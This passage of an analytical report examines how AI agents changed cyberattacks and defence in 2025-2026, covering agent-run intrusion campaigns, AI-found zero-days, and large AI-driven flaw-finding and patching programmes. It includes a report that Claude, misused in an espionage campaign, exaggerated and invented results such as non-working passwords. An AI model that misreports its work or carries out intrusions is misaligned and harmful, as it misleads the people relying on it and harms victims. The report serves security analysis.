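Three weeks is also a short time to judge by. Microsoft warned that intruders could be saving their access for later, and that stolen passwords would still work after the owner patched. Hundreds of backdoors were still in place in the United States at the end of March. The FBI then got court permission to delete one early group's remaining backdoors from victims' machines without asking the owners first. Nobody seems to have published a later count of how many of the 30,000 organisations were seriously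 harmed.

The MOVEit attacks fit the labour explanation less well. Clop didn't need to explore each victim's network, because the files worth stealing were on the server it had broken into. It could therefore steal from many victims almost as easily as it could break in, but it did not collect payments on the same scale. According to Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, only a tiny percentage of the victims tried to negotiate.

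There were signs that Clop had more victims than it could handle. It told them to get in touch within seven days, whereas extortionists normally make the first approach. ITPro's *MOVEit cyber attack* reports speculation that the group had lost control of the operation. Its website was so slow that hardly anyone could download what it had leaked. Coveware, however, puts more weight on the victims' choices. Fewer companies paid because they had realised that paying a thief to keep data private achieves almost nothing.

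Clop responded by demanding much larger ransoms. Coveware estimated that it would earn $75 million to $100 million from a handful of victims, each paying several times the average ransom of $740,000. At $3 million each, that would be 25 to 33 victims. WannaCry demanded the same modest sum from everyone and collected very little. A mass attack can evidently be profitable even if almost nobody pays, provided the attacker can find the few victims who will pay a great deal.

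Coveware also describes mass attacks on network storage devices, in which criminals usually refuse to negotiate because they would have to pay people to do it. They set a low fixed price and accept that many victims won't pay. This is some of the most direct evidence that the labour needed after a break-in has limited what attackers earn from small victims. An AI system that could negotiate cheaply would let attackers set a different price for each victim.

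Attacks that lock a whole company's files take the most work and bring in the most money per victim. In the second quarter of 2023, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell to 34%, then a record low. Coveware saw far fewer attacks that quarter from groups specialising in small businesses, and the median victim was getting larger. Small businesses apparently became safer because attacking them was no longer worth the effort. That protection would weaken if attacks took little effort.

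In the Exchange attacks, the work attackers still had to do after breaking in was probably an important part of a small organisation's remaining protection. That work protected MOVEit's victims much less, because their data had been stolen before anyone had to negotiate.

Criminals have been speeding up this later work without much help from AI. In some attacks, one group gains access and passes it to another, which does the rest. Mandiant found this in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, and the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds. The first group now often installs the second group's software instead of selling the access on a forum. The second group may still need people to do its part. In one case, about 70 minutes passed before anyone from that group began working inside the victim's network.

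### Healey's comparison with the worm years

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, was working at an investment bank when Slammer struck. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while its staff patched. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey argues that AI will soon bring back the conditions of 1999 to 2004, when a new worm caused widespread disruption every few months.

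Healey divides what attackers rely on into vulnerability and deception. A spy who wants to stay inside a ministry for a year depends on deception, while an attacker who will take any victim depends mostly on vulnerable machines being plentiful. In Healey's account, vulnerability caused most of the trouble in the worm years and will again as AI finds tens of thousands of flaws faster than defenders can patch them. He expects things to improve only after a painful period in which the old flaws are found and owners fix or replace the software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, too, attackers gain first and defenders later.

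Healey, drawing on Johansmeyer's work, puts the cost of the worms at over $250 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer's own list adds up to $293 billion for 1998 to 2004, which is 82% of all the losses he found up to 2025. About $178 billion of that came from three worms, Sobig, MyDoom and ILOVEYOU, which arrived by email and spread mainly by crudely deceiving people into opening the attachment. Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser, which could break into machines through software flaws without anyone's help, together cost less than $11 billion, or under 4% of the total. The losses are therefore poor evidence of what unpatched flaws alone can do.

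The estimates are also weak, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. Many come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses, which are often copied from one another. For MyDoom, he found figures from $4 billion to $38.5 billion and chose $38 billion, partly because it matched the estimate from mi2g, a security firm that critics had accused of spreading fear. Using the lowest MyDoom figure and changing nothing else would reduce the total for Healey's years to about $226 billion.

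Healey gives three reasons why the worm years ended. First, customers and governments pushed Microsoft to make the software that the worms attacked much safer. At one point, 8,500 employees stopped adding features to Windows for two months to work on security. Second, a modern security industry grew up and gave companies several layers of defence. Third, the attackers changed from the mid-2000s, as professional criminals and intelligence agencies found quieter ways to get money and information.

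Only the first two reasons made mass attacks harder. The third is that many capable people found something better to do, and they could return to mass attacks if the attacks became more rewarding. Clop had already done so in 2023. Microsoft's pause would also be hard to repeat, because AI is finding flaws in the products of many makers at once, including some that have closed down, and no single company could fix most of these flaws.

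Some of Healey's evidence for the speed of the change is doubtful. He says the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, but a fall that steep can come largely from how people count. His case doesn't really depend on this figure, because the Exchange attacks had already shown that attackers could compromise tens of thousands of organisations within days.

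### What has changed since 2004

Slammer's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for six months. Many machines now get updates automatically. In 2021, Microsoft added a temporary fix for one of the Exchange flaws to its antivirus program, which protected some servers before anyone had patched them. This probably helped the share of vulnerable servers fall as fast as it did, but the decline was still too slow for the organisations that attackers reached in the first three days.

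Some machines also do not use automatic updates. Most of the NHS computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but they lacked the patch. Healey points out that factory equipment, medical devices and home routers often lack the usual protections.

Cloud hosting spared many organisations in the Exchange attacks, and a small company that moves its email to a large provider benefits from that provider's security staff. But hosting also makes many customers depend on the same software. The MOVEit flaw affected the cloud version as well as the one customers ran themselves. An attacker who gets in before the provider patches may be able to steal from all of its customers at once.

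Backups let a victim recover without paying, and no NHS organisation paid WannaCry's ransom. But backups don't prevent disruption in the meantime, and the NHS had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Backups also don't help against a thief who threatens to publish stolen files, and ransomware groups now target the backups first. In one 2025 case that Mandiant investigated, the attackers wiped millions of backup files from cloud storage.

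However, the same outage does more damage as organizations become more dependent on software. WannaCry disrupted 46 NHS trusts that didn't report an infection, many of which had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution. Staff used pen and paper instead, and sent messages from their own phones.

Even so, measured losses have fallen. No event since 2009 has reached the $14.8 billion average for Johansmeyer's list, although the world depends on computers far more than it did then. He takes this as a sign that security has matured, and he may well be right about single, very large events. But his list leaves out attacks on a single victim, whatever they cost. If AI lets criminals attack ten thousand small companies separately, none of those attacks would appear on it.

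## Attacks carried out with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, attackers used programs to break into tens of thousands of Exchange servers, but people had to do most of the work that followed. Since mid-2025, some attackers have given much of this kind of work to AI agents, systems that receive a goal and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. If a shortage of skilled people has been protecting weak organisations, that protection should start to fail in these attacks.

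### The first cases

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into networks and steal passwords. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) reports that Claude also worked out which data to steal and how much money to demand, and wrote the extortion emails. Such work had made small victims hardly worth attacking. People still directed this operation closely, however.

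In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as which stolen data to keep.

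In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's time, so one person could in principle have supervised about 25 such intrusions at once. Anthropic estimates that people supplied 10–20% of the effort over the whole campaign. At that rate, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets as it could by hand, though its size would still limit the number. The attackers also had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

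The next attackers were far less skilled but had many more victims. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. They got in through weak passwords on machines that didn't require a second proof of identity, and AWS saw no sign that they had used a flaw in the firewalls. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools, but AWS doesn't estimate how much of the work the AI did.

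At several organisations the attackers then copied the complete database of staff accounts and tried to reach the backups, as criminals often do before deploying ransomware. AWS does not report that they deployed any. The number of victims is uncertain because some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls.

When the attackers met strong defences, they gave up and went after easier targets. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures against patched machines and described one victim's main systems as well protected. They did try to break into the better-defended organisations, and failing there left them more time for organisations with weaker defences.

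In May 2026 Google reported what it described as the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. The flaw was in a popular free program for managing computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the program's maker, and a patch followed. There may have been no victims, so the case is better evidence of what criminals were attempting than of what they could do.

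### Ready-made agents in autumn 2026

These attackers had put together their own systems, but in July 2026 a ready-made one, ARTEX, became available as a free download. It directs AI agents through a test of an organisation's security, and attackers were misusing it by August. An FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes its use in attacks on finance, government, healthcare and several other sectors. In South Korea, criminals used it to steal personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions.

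The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and professional testers run some of these pages, so the count does not show how many attackers use ARTEX.

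The Hacker News also describes two large campaigns that used ARTEX. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had carried out an attack through ConnectWise, a software supplier. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have within a cloud service. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike found that another China-based group, Vapor Panda, had attacked more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries, and had planted malicious software at nine of them, or less than 5%.

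Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was also reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission. Martin doesn't describe the damage or how much of the work the AI did.

Amazon uncovered an attack on universities in East Asia that used a similar program, Cairn. The attack began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. A human operator supplied a list of internet addresses and a goal, and the agents chose the steps. On one server they found MONAI Label, a free program for labelling medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in the program and exploited it within about 11 minutes. They later gained full control of the server, and the operator directed them into a second university's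 network, which was also running MONAI Label.

Other attempts in the same campaign failed. One took 148 actions over 16 hours, and another tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. A skilled person would probably have stopped much sooner, but an operator using agents can let them continue because a failed attempt uses only some computing time.

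The MONAI Label case is the clearest example so far of the danger that Carlini and colleagues predicted for obscure software. Eleven minutes of an agent's time costs so little that the money from one victim might cover the search. A year earlier, Adkins and colleagues had suggested that attackers might start looking for flaws during an attack instead of months in advance. But one quick success doesn't show that most obscure programs have flaws this easy to find.

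In November Google also found an AI system designed to study security patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Google's analysts had already suspected this use of AI because attacks on n-days had risen. Such a system would give organisations less time to patch, but its discovery does not show that it was used against anyone.

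| Attack | Known targets | What AI did | Known result | New flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude (September 2025) | About 30 | 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of break-ins | – |
| FortiGate firewalls (January–February 2026) | – | Planned attacks and wrote tools | Over 600 firewalls | No |
| AI-built zero-day (reported May 2026) | – | Helped to find the flaw and write the exploit | Probably failed | Yes |
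| Universities (September 2026) | Several universities | Chose and carried out the steps | One server, then a second network | Yes |
| ConnectWise (reported October 2026) | Over 2,250 tenants | Tried to sign in, possibly more | Privileged access in several cases | – |
| Vapor Panda (October 2026) | Over 200 | – | Malicious software at nine | – |
| European Commission (October 2026) | One | – | Break-in | – |

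A dash means that the sources named here don't give the information.

### Signs of a wider increase

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, an article about the agency's annual review, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

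The two statements are compatible. The review covers the year to 31 August, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), so it stops just before the rise begins. The first statement is also about attacks that involve AI, while the second is about exploitation by any means. If attackers who used ordinary tools in August had switched to ARTEX by October, AI-assisted attacks would have risen sharply even if the total had stayed the same.

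The NCSC bases its statement on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers access they could use later, according to agency statements quoted by Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. Neither the NCSC's statement nor the article gives the number of incidents. The agency also describes the new tools as noisy, meaning easy to detect, so organisations may be noticing a larger share of attacks than they did when people carried them out more quietly.

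Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate, and more than 700 reports above what that rate would have produced. The regulator's figures count reports rather than separate attacks, so a single break-in at a large supplier, like some of those in the MOVEit attacks, could account for the whole increase if every affected customer filed its own report. Reports can also be filed well after the attack.

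The Japanese regulator's total counts cases whether or not they involved AI. Observers suspect that many did, but there is no firm count. Britain's NCSC has identified a rise in attacks with AI but has given no total. Both increases came within a few months of ARTEX's release, which suggests a possible link, though a large breach at a Japanese supplier in the same weeks would have raised Japan's total in much the same way.

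The FBI's evidence is the hardest to weigh. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warns of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. The bureau relies on its investigations and on reports it has received, and gives no count. Such attacks began before October, since the FBI's November alert dates the misuse of ARTEX to August or earlier.

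(The term "super intelligence" in the title does not mean that the attackers had unusually powerful systems. The FBI uses it in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as explained by Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.)

CISA went slightly further that week, saying it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It did not distinguish failed attempts from break-ins. The series of technology outages that many Americans had just experienced in November adds little evidence of such attacks. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the outages to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident.

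### How investigators know that AI was involved

Investigators often have to infer that attackers used AI. Google attributed the zero-day exploit to AI with "high confidence" because its code had textbook formatting, tutorial-style notes and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit.

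The FBI looks for quick decisions, rapid changes after a failed request, and traces of the ARTEX name. But ordinary attack programs are also fast, and an attacker can remove the name. Investigators could therefore mistake ordinary automation for AI, or miss an AI system that leaves no obvious trace.

Direct records exist for a few cases, mostly because the attackers were careless or used an AI model whose provider was monitoring its use. The FortiGate attackers left their plans and their victims' details on a public server. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon learned about the university attacks because the operator's Cairn system had no login, so anyone could read its instructions and results. Anthropic could study the espionage campaign in detail because the group used Claude, though it acknowledges that it can see only how its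 own model is used.

More careful attackers are probably under-represented among known attacks, because when attackers run an open model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of what they did. The FBI's alert says Chinese models, mostly cheap ones from DeepSeek, were the most common in the attackers' ARTEX systems that analysts examined.

Even good records may take time to appear. The MONAI Label attack began in early September, and CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities 76 days later, on 23 November. If the operator had protected the server with a password, the flaw might not be on the list at all. This supports the view that lists of exploited flaws for the first half of 2026, which showed no wave of attacks, were partly out of date.

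Nearly all the companies behind these reports sell AI, security or both. Anthropic argues in its report that Claude is crucial for defence, Google promotes its own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, and AWS recommends its security products. These commercial interests are a good reason to discount phrases such as "unprecedented", but the specific findings are often less alarming than such phrases suggest, or less flattering to the companies. Anthropic described the misuse of Claude and admitted that it had made things up, and AWS emphasised how often the FortiGate attackers failed.

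Nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without AI. AWS judges that the FortiGate campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That may be true of the work inside victims' networks. But criminals were trying common passwords on thousands of machines long before language models existed, so the compromise of 600 firewalls is by itself weak evidence of what AI added.

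### Whether these victims would once have been left alone

Most of the named targets were never protected by a shortage of attackers in the way that a dental practice was. Foreign ministries, large technology companies and the European Commission have interested skilled spies for decades, and AI agents let those spies work faster.

The FortiGate victims are the best candidates for organisations that the scarcity of skilled attackers used to protect. AWS found no preference for any sector, and the attackers seem to have broken into whatever was poorly secured, in regions from West Africa to Northern Europe. Many of these organisations were probably of little interest to a skilled criminal with limited time. This is a guess, because AWS doesn't name the victims or give their sizes.

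The FBI's alert points to a different kind of neglected target. ARTEX is good at exploiting an organisation's secondary systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals, old services and programs set up by a single department. The server with the medical-imaging program may have been one of these. A skilled intruder with a week to work would probably start with a large organisation's most valuable systems, while an agent can try every system. Herd-based security may therefore be failing for neglected machines in valuable organisations before it fails for small organisations as a whole.

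There has been no well-documented wave of AI attacks on small businesses, but break-ins at such businesses rarely come to light, so the lack of reports is only mildly reassuring. The detailed accounts of AI attacks also omit what each attack cost and earned, so they don't show whether attacking the least lucrative victims has become profitable.

### Simultaneous attacks or just more of them

Agents can work on many targets in parallel, and the ConnectWise attackers tried to access more than 2,250 tenants through one supplier. This came closest to a simultaneous attack, though far fewer sign-ins are known to have succeeded than were attempted. The FortiGate attackers averaged about 15 firewalls a day, far slower than the Exchange attackers of 2021, who used no AI agents.

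Agents have so far made more difference to the work after a break-in. By the same calculation as for the Zero Energy tests, an intruder who gets privileged access in three hours has a 47% chance of finishing unnoticed if the organisation takes four hours on average to notice, and an 88% chance if it takes a day. The noise that the agents make should help defenders, but only at organisations that monitor their systems.

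The autumn increase also resembles one way that many organisations can fail at around the same time without sharing any software. Many attackers adopted the same new tool within weeks of its release, so their attacks could fall in the same season even if each used a different weakness. A shared tool could also give defenders common signs to look for, at least until attackers change it.

### Mostly old weaknesses

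Two of the attacks in the table used zero-days. The NCSC found that the attacks it has seen exploited no new weaknesses, and says the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capability. It concludes that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of these attacks. CISA similarly says the new tools have changed the pace of attacks and the number of targets, but not the methods.

This is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice. For the rest, it matches Murphy and Stone's prediction that attackers would eventually exploit weaknesses that had been there all along. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expresses a similar view, saying that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

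The university attack was an exception. No patch for MONAI Label existed, so prompt patching would not have helped, but keeping the server off the open internet might have.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

Horne warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The annual review rated it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also forecast that China and Russia would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then.

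According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, a forecast that matters more to trailing-edge organisations. The autumn attacks already look rather like this, in that agents tried familiar weaknesses at one organisation after another. Depending on what "at scale" means, the forecast may come true well before 2028.

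In 2025 the NCSC predicted that a divide would grow over two years between organisations that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and those that fell behind. The FortiGate attackers gave up on strong defences and kept attacking weak ones, which would produce such a divide.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains that the agency's assessment team draws on classified intelligence as well as academic and industry sources, so outsiders can't fully check these forecasts. The forecasts are also mostly about whether certain attacks will happen. A single ransomware attack on one power company would fulfil the "highly likely" forecast but would provide little information about the risk to ten thousand small firms.

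The agency expects AI's relative benefit to attackers and defenders to change over time. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, thinks AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. According to the annual review, defenders still have the structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, provided they invest in doing so. An organisation with old software and nobody watching its network gets little benefit from owning its systems until it can pay someone to fix and monitor them.

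## What defenders have gained from finding and fixing flaws at scale

Defenders got first access to one of the strongest models for finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. A discovery protects people only after someone has confirmed the flaw, told the software's maintainers, written a fix and installed it on the affected machines.

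### From a suspected flaw to a protected machine

Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for each step, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude suspects a flaw | 37,966 | – |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 | 17% of suspected |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 | 94% of reviewed |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | 13% of suspected |
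| Maintainers reply | 3,635 | 71% of reported |
| Maintainers release a fix | 629 | 12% of reported |
| Users install the fix | Not measured | – |

Most findings stall before anyone has reviewed them. Claude can flag a possible flaw with little effort, but a security firm then has to reproduce it, judge its severity and write a report. Even among the confirmed findings, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source program. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the firms' review, so the rows of the table don't form a strict sequence.

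Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, up from one in sixteen in May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Between the two counts, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day, while Claude flagged about 90 new suspected flaws a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the remaining reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

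In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had a patch by then, so the average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers fixed quickly. It would then understate how long patching takes, as a mean time to patch does when it ignores unpatched machines.

The last step, getting fixes onto affected machines, may be the slowest. Many open-source programs are components of other products, and the maker of each product has to adopt a fix before its customers can install it. Moody's median of 107 days for flaws without known attacks is a rough guide to how long customers then take. If an available fix is installed on half the affected machines by then, and one reported flaw in eight has a fix, the average reported flaw is gone from about 6% of the machines that had it.

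### Disputes over the count

VulnCheck, which has followed Glasswing from the outside, thinks much less of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". Anthropic's total of 629 is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck itself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the list. A flaw can have a CVE and no fix, but most maintainers prefer to publish the two together.

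An earlier VulnCheck figure has a worse version of the same problem. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 AI-found flaws against a 90-day disclosure deadline and counted 27 patches by 21 July. But Garrity had already counted 27 in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so the July count mostly reflects an out-of-date ledger.

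Anthropic has marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck also takes these as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but this seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. That is a small number, but it came from only a few months of searching.

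VulnCheck has a stronger case on accuracy. The firms' 94% includes real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because no attacker could reach the faulty code. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have ruled on 25 reports from a newer Anthropic service and accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. That 24% acceptance rate is probably too low an estimate for most software, because no firm had reviewed the reports and people had already searched curl unusually thoroughly.

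*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026, Glasswing's 23,000 findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. By November, attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws. VulnCheck thinks this undermines the claim that such flaws are dangerous, but attacks would also be rare if defenders fixed the flaws first. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic now has digital fingerprints for each finding it has reported or plans to report, which can prove that a finding existed but not that it was important.

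### Programmes that also write the patch

OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which began in June 2026, tries to reduce maintainers' workload too. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the fix (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). A selected project gets one engineer for a week.

By Trail of Bits' running totals for 72 codebases, its engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 472. That is 23% of the reported issues, compared with 12% for Anthropic. The comparison slightly favours Patch the Planet, because its maintainers apply to join and are presumably ready to act on what they receive. Some of the issues may also be ordinary bugs. Even so, two-thirds of the issues had no patch, although the programme's purpose is to write patches.

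Willing maintainers can fix flaws very quickly. In the first week, the maintainers of aiohttp, a toolkit for web programs, fixed eight problems within hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*.

Companies that repair their own code have done better than either programme. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies could decide for themselves what was worth fixing and did not have to persuade a volunteer.

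Firefox also provides rare evidence of how a fix affects attackers. OpenAI found a flaw in the browser with GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into popular products. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody succeeded against it. OpenAI says the patch prompted the withdrawals. If so, several teams had been relying on the same flaw, and one fix blocked all their attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this benefit when searchers tend to find the same flaws. OpenAI's researchers also helped to remove three flaws from Chrome within days of programmers adding them. Defenders need to work at that speed if they are ever to exhaust the stock of flaws.

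### The load on those who fix

Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in late 2025. It fixed 622 in July 2026, 1,415 in October and about 1,095 in November (gHale, 2026, *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). About half of the November flaws only let someone who already has access to a machine gain more control over it.

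The number of flaws that attackers were using has not risen with the number found. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws by the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. It makes that judgement when it publishes a fix, so the count includes zero-days but leaves out attacks that begin after the patch. Only one of the November flaws, a weakness in Outlook, was already in use. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) notes that a researcher had found it with Claude.

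Microsoft can put more staff on the problem, but many open-source projects depend on a few people. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports of flaws after people had sent it many worthless ones written by AI. The reports have since improved a great deal, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But they are no less work, because a maintainer can dismiss a worthless report in a few minutes, while a correct one needs a fix, a test and a new release. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

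Anthropic is nevertheless trying to remove its own bottleneck. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which regularly checks open-source projects for free. It sends the results without human review, but only to maintainers who ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). More findings will reach maintainers this way, but whether they fix more flaws depends on how much time they spend on mistaken reports.

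Most Windows users receive a month's fixes as one update, so they don't have to install a thousand fixes one by one. But someone still has to make sure the update doesn't break anything.

Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs a company $50,000. Two weeks of testing would save it $500 on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000, the testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is below 0.1%. For a company that attackers were unlikely to reach, patching slowly may have been sensible. If the chance rises to 1%, the same two weeks cost $5,000 in expected losses, and the company should install the update without testing it first and accept some outages.

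### The November outages

Some people saw that trade-off in a run of failures in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the incidents and the explanations.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, and a failed server upgrade |
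| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, App Store and support | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins | A technical issue |
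| 17 November | National Security Agency | Internal classified network | Patching of PHP |

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October, an urgent warning about flaws in it set off a rush to patch, according to AP's *Rush to Patch AI-Discovered Software Vulnerability that Could Impact 70% of Websites* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key part in discovering the flaws, according to Forlini's *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026).

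Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the National Security Agency's failure to that rush, saying the patching had left some systems unable to restart as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days, though intelligence work apparently continued. The agency had described the cause more mildly, as routine maintenance. Other people support Clayton's account, including an unnamed source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). That article also says it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw. If the agency was installing the October fixes, AI probably helped find it.

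So the link holds, with some uncertainty, for one of the seven failures. Officials and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack or a common cause, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Microsoft has not explained what its summer fix was for, so the fix may not have been related to security. A cluster of seven is also weak evidence of a trend, because journalists look harder for outages once a few large ones have made the news.

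The National Security Agency's case is still discouraging for an ordinary company. The agency has far more technical staff than almost any other organization, yet a patch disabled its internal network for most of a week.

### Protection that does not depend on being overlooked

The evidence is strongest for automatic updates. In the Qualys records, laptops and desktops, most of which update themselves, got their patches fastest. Automatic updates may not be the only reason, since laptops are also easier to restart than a hospital's servers. Automatic updates also make everyone depend on the supplier's testing, and a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed its customers' computers. They can't help with a product that nobody maintains any more.

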